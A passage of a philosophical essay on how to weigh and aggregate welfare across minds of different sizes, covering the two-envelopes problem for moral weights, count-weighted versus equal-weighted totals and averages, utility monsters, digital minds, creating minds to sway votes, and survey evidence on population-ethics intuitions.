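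The sum also includes the mouse together with a cell of air on the other side of the world. If the state of that cell is unrelated to warmth, adding it leaves the posterior unchanged, so the mouse counts again. In a world with infinitely many cells, this happens infinitely many times. Oesterheld notes that the total may be infinite and suggests comparing two histories by adding up the differences between them, but the formula still counts one mouse repeatedly.

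If every overlapping group of neurons in a brain counted separately, one whale could matter more than all living humans combined, which *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* calls absurd. One remedy is to count only one system from each set of overlapping systems. Integrated information theory does something like this. It identifies consciousness with a maximum of integrated information, which is roughly the information in a whole system beyond what its parts contain separately. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that whether a system has the maximum depends on what else it is compared with, so one system could be conscious while an exact physical duplicate of it was not. Someone could still use the rule only to avoid double counting, without claiming that the systems they leave out have no experiences.

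### Degrees of meeting a standard

Even someone who knew everything about a chicken's brain might be unsure whether the chicken suffers, because "suffer" is vague. Under a loose enough standard, the Windows Task Manager has a simple model of its own attention, since it tracks what the computer is working on. Stricter standards might require thoughts about one's own thoughts.

A graded model of moral weight deals with this by listing many precise standards. For each standard s, let R be the range between an animal's worst and best welfare, or 0 if the animal doesn't meet the standard. Let p be the probability that the standard is the right one to use, and let a be how much welfare of that kind matters. The animal's expected weight is

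p₁a₁R₁ + p₂a₂R₂ + …

Weighting by neuron counts is a special case, in which each additional neuron meets one more standard.

Suppose humans meet every standard and chickens meet standards with a combined probability of 80%. A chicken's expected weight could still be almost any share of a human's, not necessarily 80%. For example, suppose there are two standards, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and chickens meet only the first. Suppose also that R is 1 wherever an animal meets a standard, and that a₁ is 1.

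| Importance of the standard chickens fail (a₂) | Chicken | Human | Chicken's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.80002 | 99.998% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 200,000.8 | 0.0004% |

These tiny shares require near certainty that chickens fail the important standard. If there is a 1% chance that they meet it, the share in the last row rises to about 1%. If chickens have an independent 80% chance of meeting each standard, their share is 80% whatever the values of a. But the model does not determine those values.

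### Two elephants and a human

The difficulty resembles an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and the other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. So on average it seems to hold 1.25 times as much as yours, which suggests you should switch. But you could have made the same argument for switching if you had picked the other envelope.

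In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik applies this to a choice between sparing one human from pain and sparing two elephants. He uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Suppose you give a 50% probability to humans and elephants having equal weight, and 50% to their weights being proportional to their neuron counts. If the human counts as 1, the two elephants together count as 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so you should help the elephants. If the two elephants together count as 1, the human counts as 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

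The answer changes because the choice of unit affects how much influence each view gets. With the human fixed at 1, the total at stake is 3 under equal weights and 1.5 under neuron weights. With the elephants fixed instead, the total is 1.5 under equal weights and 3 under neuron weights.

Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose you care only about activity in certain pleasure centers, which scientists have measured in humans but not yet in elephants. The human's value is then known, and the elephants' expected value really is 1.25 times as high. But if you are unsure which moral view to accept, the views have no common unit. Multiplying all the values on the neuron view by 1,000 doesn't change which choices are best on that view, yet it changes the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants.

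Oesterheld's formula has this problem even within one structure. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the average, and Oesterheld leaves the choice between them open.

Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which each view controls a share of one's resources and bargains with the others. One could instead give each view the same range, which in his example makes helping the human exactly as good as helping the elephants. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, warns that several methods that avoid comparing theories, including equal-variance scaling, can recommend a series of choices that every theory under consideration rates worse than the opposite choices.

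### Holding human welfare fixed

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that much of the uncertainty about animals is factual. People know how bad suffering is from their own experience, whichever theory explains it. A sprained ankle didn't hurt less after scientists learned that humans have about 86 billion neurons, not 100 billion. Similarly, someone who values water and learns that ice is water finds that the world contains more water, but the water they already knew about is worth the same. So we should hold the value of human welfare fixed and ask how much of the same kind of welfare a chicken has.

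The essay uses an example from Holden Karnofsky to show what this implies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests matter 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they don't matter at all. If we hold the human's weight fixed, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5% of a human's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 is not. If we hold the chicken's weight fixed instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so a human's expected weight is infinite and helping the humans is always better.

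This solution leaves some moral uncertainty, because a person might be unsure whether a certain pain matters half as much or twice as much as a certain disappointment. The problem then arises again within a single human life. The essay recommends doing the calculation separately for each human interest and then using something like a moral parliament. Chickens could still get fairly high weight if they probably have a modest share of each interest. But someone who thinks that only rational beings have moral claims may not disagree about how much of anything a chicken has.

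A commenter on the essay objects that knowing how a stubbed toe feels doesn't settle how much welfare humans have under one theory compared with another. If one theory makes welfare proportional to the number of neurons and another to the square of that number, the second might imply that humans have far more welfare. The author replies that both theories are meant to explain the same stubbed toe, so it should be equally bad under both.

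A harder case involves a human and an alien who agree that alien suffering is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as human suffering. The human fixes the weight of human suffering at 1 and gives alien suffering an expected weight of 1.25, while the alien does the reverse. Each will therefore choose to help the other's species even if they are 10% better at helping their own, because 1.25 is more than 1.1. Both species will then get less help than if each had helped their own.

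The author accepts that the human and the alien may disagree, since neither knows what the other's suffering is like. Another commenter replies that this looks like a mistake, because people who didn't yet know which species they belonged to could predict that they would later give something up to switch. The author answers that the human and the alien could agree to each help their own species instead, but only if they can communicate.

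## Adding, creating and dividing minds

The human and the alien both exist whatever either of them decides. Many other choices affect which minds will exist, and for those it matters a great deal whether judgments are evidence of value or make things valuable. If ten vets inspect a new barn and think it is good for hens, and ninety more inspect it and agree, the farmer can be surer that it is good, but the barn is no better than before. If a hundred hens enjoy the barn instead of ten, there is ten times as much enjoyment, and if judgments make things valuable, that can make the outcome better.

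Suppose a large mind makes 1,000 judgments about its own life, averaging +0.5, where 0 is neither good nor bad. Then 1,000 small minds come into existence, and each makes one judgment of +0.1 about its own life. Nothing changes for the large mind.

| Rule | Large mind alone | With 1,000 small minds |
|---|---|---|
| Count-weighted total | 500 | 600 |
| Count-weighted average | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Equal-weighted total | 0.5 | 100.5 |
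| Equal-weighted average | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both totals rise and both averages fall. Someone who ranks outcomes by their totals should therefore welcome the small minds, while someone who ranks them by their averages should regret the addition, even though the small minds harm nobody and each is mildly glad to be alive. The small minds add a fifth to the count-weighted total but make the equal-weighted total 201 times as large.

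Now suppose the same 2,000 judgments are about a shared question, such as how good a new farming law is. A total can't answer this, because it would rise with every favourable judgment even if the law stayed the same. The count-weighted average is an estimate of how good the law is. If single judgments typically miss the truth by about 1 and their errors are independent, adding the small minds moves the estimate from 0.5, give or take 0.03, to 0.3, give or take 0.02. The estimate falls because the small minds rate the law lower than the large one does, but their arrival doesn't make the law worse. If they had all rated it +0.5, only the margin of error would have changed, becoming smaller.

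### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that, however happy a population is, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living has more total happiness. Anyone who ranks outcomes by total happiness must therefore prefer the larger population. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Weighting only changes how many small minds are needed to outweigh the large one. With equal weighting, six small minds at +0.1 have a greater total than the large mind at +0.5, while with count weighting it takes 5,001. Count weighting also allows the problem to arise with just one other mind. A giant mind that makes a million judgments averaging +0.001 has a total of 1,000, twice that of the large mind, although its life is barely worth living.

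The philosopher Jeff Sebo has discussed a version with insects, the "rebugnant conclusion", on which a huge population of small animals could be better than a small population of large ones. The earlier estimates of 10¹⁸ insects and 10¹⁰ humans give 100 million insects for each person. If weight is proportional to neurons, one person counts as much as 860,000 insects with 100,000 neurons each, so all insects together have about 116 times the weight of humanity. If human lives average +0.5, insects have the greater total when their lives average more than about +0.004. That threshold rises to about +0.04 if there is only a 10% chance that insects feel anything.

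In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that the general principles in Sebo's *The Moral Circle* and two other recent books invite a radical downgrading of human interests. They complain that all three books play this down and recommend fairly conservative policies instead.

Averages avoid the repugnant conclusion but lead to the sadistic conclusion, that adding minds with bad lives can be better than adding minds with good lives. Adding the 1,000 small minds at +0.1 lowers the count-weighted average from 0.5 to 0.300. Adding 153 small minds in agony, each rated −1, lowers it only to 0.301, so by this measure adding the minds in agony is better. Equal weighting has the same problem, since adding one small mind at −0.2 gives an average of 0.15, while adding the 1,000 at +0.1 gives 0.10.

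How many small minds there could be depends on the resources each one needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds ranging from insect-like ones to a superintelligence with more computing power than all of humanity. Total welfare is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, and with a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only if something special happened near our own scale, which they find a suspicious coincidence. If each judgment takes the same resources, count weighting makes size irrelevant, while equal weighting favors the smallest minds that count at all.

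### Cutting a mind in two

Suppose someone divides the large mind into two minds that make 500 judgments each, still averaging +0.5. The count-weighted total stays at 500. The equal-weighted total doubles from 0.5 to 1, although there are no new judgments. (If each half went on to make 1,000 judgments, the count-weighted total would double too, but that is closer to copying a mind than to dividing it.)

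Under other rules, cutting a mind in half can change the total weight. The two halves together weigh 1.41 times as much as the whole if weight is proportional to the square root of the number of judgments, and half as much if it is proportional to the square. Count weighting is the only rule based on the number of judgments under which no cut changes the total weight. If no cut changes the total, we can keep cutting until each piece makes a single judgment, so a mind that makes n judgments must weigh n times as much as a mind that makes one.

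This indifference has practical advantages. In the running example, a large mind that slightly prefers option A faces 400 small minds that prefer B. Under equal weighting, the large mind loses badly, but it would win by splitting into 801 minds that all kept its opinion. Under count weighting, it would gain nothing by splitting. We also wouldn't need to know how many subjects a split-brain patient or an octopus contains, as long as we could count the judgments.

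Schwitzgebel's *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) describes beings that would exploit a rule of equal shares. A "fission/fusion monster" can divide into separate individuals at will and merge again later, keeping all their memories. It might become a million individuals, claim a vote and a welfare cookie for each, and then merge back into one individual who has received all the cookies.

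The main objection is that boundaries between minds matter morally. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and they often use it against utilitarianism, which can seem to treat many people's lives as parts of one big life. Suppose one mind makes 900 judgments of +1 and 100 of −1. Its own good moments outweigh its bad ones. Now suppose 900 small minds make one judgment of +1 each and 100 others make one of −1 each. The total is 800 in both cases, but in the second, a hundred minds have lives with nothing good in them, and the happiness of the other minds doesn't compensate them.

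Ordinary intuitions support this objection less than one might expect. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine a world in which some people are extremely happy and the rest extremely unhappy. On average, participants thought 75.6% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Others imagined a world in which everyone is happy part of the time and unhappy the rest, and their average answer was 75.0% of the time. When the researchers specified that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, the figures were 61.8% and 60.4%. The difference between people and times was not statistically significant in either case.

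Each participant saw only one version, though, so nobody had to consider whether the difference mattered. A person could also set the same threshold for both worlds and still object to making one individual suffer for another's benefit.

Someone who wants to respect the boundaries between minds could keep count weighting but give extra priority to minds whose lives are bad overall. Dividing a mind would then matter again. If the mind with 900 good judgments and 100 bad ones were divided so that one piece had all the bad ones, that piece would have a terrible life and would get extra priority that the whole mind did not.

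### Vast minds as utility monsters

Robert Nozick invented the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to sacrifice everything for the monster. In the weighted sum, a monster could have either enormous ratings or an enormous weight. Shulman and Bostrom similarly distinguish a "super-beneficiary", which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from a "super-patient", which has superhuman moral status. A super-patient's interests count for more than ours even when they are no stronger. Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible, because some think humans already have full moral status and nothing could have more.

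Count weighting turns any vast mind into something like a super-patient. If a mind makes 10 billion judgments, raising its average rating by 0.001 adds 10 million to the total. Lowering the ratings of 10,000 large minds, with 1,000 judgments each, from +0.5 to −0.4 subtracts only 9 million. Count weighting would therefore justify turning 10,000 good lives into bad ones to give the vast mind a tiny benefit.

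But the total would be the same if the 10 billion judgments belonged to ten million separate minds with 1,000 judgments each. Ten thousand lives would then be ruined to give ten million beings a tiny benefit each. Many people find that just as objectionable, which suggests that much of the problem is adding up tiny benefits rather than letting one mind count for a lot. Parfit likewise found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times as large.

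*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for failing to distinguish a giant mind from a crowd of minds. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first way they list to create one is to produce huge numbers of digital minds. How much the distinction matters depends on how minds are weighted. Under count weighting, a giant and a crowd with the same judgments have the same claim. Under equal weighting, the crowd can outweigh humanity, but the giant counts as one mind.

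Each rule is therefore vulnerable to a different kind of monster. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that utility monsters are a problem for theories that maximize a total, and that monsters that divide and merge are a problem for theories of individual rights, which need stable, countable individuals. Count weighting handles monsters that divide but not monsters that grow.

Digital minds could make this a practical matter. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If the human and the digital minds had equal claims, the digital minds would have a very strong case for getting the energy. Simple utilitarianism would then require humans to give up everything they had.

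Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. In total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The compromise works only if there is that much wealth. If the 0.01% were too little to live on, humans would be sacrificed like the victims of Nozick's utility monster.

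### Satisfied preferences and existing preferences

The case for creating happy minds assumes that more satisfaction is better. Tomasik points out that a preference utilitarian could value either the state of having a satisfied preference or whatever the preference is for. If Chris wants domino towers, the utilitarian could value Chris being satisfied or the towers themselves.

To illustrate the difference, Tomasik imagines making everyone prefer that 2 + 2 = 4. If satisfied preferences are valuable, this would be an improvement, because everyone would have one more satisfied preference. If the aim is to satisfy the preferences people already have, it would achieve nothing, and it could do harm if new preferences interfered with the old ones.

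Count weighting makes the gift look very valuable. If each new preference counts as a judgment of +1, giving a single mind a thousand of them adds 1,000 to the total, twice what the large mind contributes over its whole life. Digital minds could be built with such preferences. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a certain red button at least once. Some philosophers count only preferences that are reasonable, or that a person endorses on reflection, or that come with real emotion. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could meet such conditions too, by building minds that love knowledge or friendship and giving them plenty of what they love in virtual reality.

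The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that a frustrated preference is bad and a satisfied one is no better than none, a view called antifrustrationism. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he writes that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". On this view, giving someone a preference that 2 + 2 = 4 adds no value. If the 1,000 small minds at +0.1 have no frustrated preferences, creating them is neutral, and the repugnant conclusion doesn't arise.

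Antifrustrationism is hard to accept because it implies that if a billion people had everything they wanted, except that one of them wished for a warmer coat, it would have been better if none of them had ever existed. Carrying out existing preferences doesn't have this implication, because most existing people want humanity to continue. If they want their grandchildren to exist and be happy, creating happy grandchildren is good for that reason. But the value of new minds then depends on what the present population wants, so a population that wanted to create miserable minds would have a reason to do so. To avoid this, we have to count the new minds' preferences too.

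### Choices that decide who judges

Counting the new minds' preferences is circular, because what we should do then depends on which minds exist, which itself depends on what we do. Tomasik suggests judging each option by the values of everyone who would exist if we chose it. For example, if option A creates someone who wishes they had never existed and option B creates someone who doesn't mind either way, then B is better, other things being equal.

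The method is less helpful when each option creates minds that favor the other. Suppose option A creates 100 minds that rate A at +0.2 and B at +0.3, and option B creates 300 minds that rate A at +0.4 and B at +0.1. Each mind makes one judgment about each option, and nobody else has a view.

| Whose ratings count | Option A | Option B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 minds that A would create | 20 | 30 | B |
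| The 300 minds that B would create | 120 | 30 | A |
| Each option's own minds, total | 20 | 30 | B |
| Each option's own minds, average | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| All 400 possible minds, total | 140 | 60 | A |

Whichever option we choose, everyone who then exists will wish we had chosen the other. Tomasik proposes judging each option by the minds that would exist under it. This avoids the circularity, but totals favor one option and averages favor the other. Adding up the ratings of all 400 possible minds favors A, but 300 of those minds would never exist if we chose A, and it is unclear why their ratings should count. If we do count them, there is also no obvious limit to how many such minds we should include.

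Another solution is to consult only the minds that will exist whatever we do. This is close to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Our choices about energy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different choices would lead to almost entirely different people in the distant future.

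In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) finds the same circular problem in proposals to build AI systems that follow the combined values of society. Someone has to decide who counts as a member of society, how to find out what each member values and how to combine the results. Society's combined values can't settle these questions, because those values don't exist until the questions are settled. The choice between equal weighting and count weighting is one of these decisions, and a vote on it would also need weights.

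In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) focus on which minds to create. They suggest preferring minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population or of other minds that will come to exist, especially if the new minds will be powerful. Minds that can think about their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But approval isn't enough, because a designer could build a miserable mind that still approved of its creation, and Bostrom and Shulman think we should try to avoid creating such minds.

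### Creating minds to win a vote

If new minds get a say, people have a reason to create minds that agree with them. Count weighting removes the incentive to divide existing minds, but not the incentive to make more. In the running example, option A wins by 40 under count weighting, so a supporter of B could win by creating another 101 small minds with the usual opinion. A supporter of A could respond by building a bigger mind, or by getting the existing large mind to make more judgments.

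Governments have long tried to influence who will be there to vote. Baum notes that many countries have forcibly sterilized members of some groups to keep their numbers down. The number of digital minds might be increased just by copying software onto new hardware. A single cyberattack might also change the values of all the copies at once, which Baum thinks could even be a reason not to give such minds a say.

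Shulman and Bostrom look for fair rules for digital minds by asking what we would accept for humans. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to deposit money for each child's support. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, a constitution might require them to share their vote with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies and each of the copies would then have a thousandth of a vote.

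Sharing a vote makes sense if votes are evidence, because exact copies with the same information provide no more evidence than one judge. The rule would no longer be justified once the copies had learned different things. It would be a terrible rule for welfare. If a flood threatened the thousand copies, a rescue service that treated them as one person would be ignoring 999 of them.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But they also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. The copies could fairly object that they were being punished for their creator's crime. Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of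 one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that some of the proposals are too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares them to an update of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that overlooks how an explosion in machine intelligence would undermine the declaration's basic categories. A fission/fusion monster, which can divide and merge, supports this criticism because there is no stable answer to how many persons it is. Counting its judgments would avoid the need to count persons, but judgments may be no easier to count.

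Creating supporters to win votes isn't always sinister. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humanity's share of resources. They acknowledge that many people would object to parents who engineered their children's values in this way, but reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. On the evidence reading, the approval of such minds would be worthless, because their designers would have made them approve whether or not the arrangement was good. On the constitutive reading, their satisfaction could still be as real as anyone else's.

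### What people think about totals and averages

The thresholds for a worthwhile world come from nine online experiments in which Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to compare populations. The paper reports a total of 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for the separate experiments add up to 4,776. Everyone in the scenarios was human, so the answers are relevant to whether to use totals or averages, but not to how much a small mind should count.

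In two of the experiments, participants thought that adding one extremely happy person to a world made it better and that adding one extremely unhappy person made it worse, by about the same amount. Most participants therefore disagreed with Narveson and Fehige, who see creating happy people as neutral. The addition mattered more to participants when the world was empty than when it already held ten billion people with neutral lives. Judging worlds by their average happiness would explain part of that pattern, but one person at +100 raises the average of ten billion people by only 0.00000001, and participants still thought the happy person made the populated world better.

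In four more experiments, people chose between whole populations. Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100 to +100. Participants were told to assume there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources.

| Choice | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Equally happy populations, one ten times as large | The larger, but the smaller when the choice was between 1 and 10 billion |
| Equally unhappy populations, one ten times as large | The smaller |
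| 4,000 people at +60, or 6,000 at +40 | The 4,000 |
| 1,000 people at +100, or 100,000 at +90 | The 100,000 |
| 1,000 people at +100, or 100,000 at +70 | No clear preference |
| 1,000 people at +100, or 1 billion at +50 | The 1,000 |
| 1,000 people at −100, or the same people plus 1,000 at −90 | The 2,000 |

People seem to care about both totals and averages. A tenfold increase in population size mattered to them when the average stayed the same, but they preferred a thousand extremely happy people to a billion fairly happy ones, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness. This is a mild form of the intuition behind the repugnant conclusion, since the fairly happy lives, at +50, are much better than barely worth living.

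The last row is the hardest to defend. Participants preferred to add 1,000 people whose suffering was close to the worst imaginable, because this raised average happiness. But when the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who would be less unhappy than the rest, participants tended to say it was bad. Of those who considered unhappy populations, 35% favored the total when answering the general question and the average when choosing between populations.

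Participants may have relied on averages partly because averages are easier to compare. The scenarios stated how happy each person was, but participants had to multiply to get the totals. In the choice between 4,000 and 6,000 people, only 47% recognized that the totals were equal. Those who got all the arithmetic right had the same preference, however, so mistakes can't fully explain it. When the researchers asked people to think carefully rather than answer intuitively, answers shifted somewhat toward totals, but people who considered unhappy populations still tended to favor adding the 1,000 people at −90.

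If these intuitions are evidence about which populations are better, having many participants strengthens that evidence less than it seems to, because asking more people would not remove a bias caused by how the question presents the numbers. The conflict between the general and the particular answers is more informative, because it shows that many participants must have given at least one wrong answer.

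On the constitutive reading, the answers are preferences about what the world should contain, and it doesn't matter whether a bias produced them. But the 1,000 people at −90 would have preferences too, and if their lives are as bad as the scenario specifies, most would presumably rather not have been created to improve an average.
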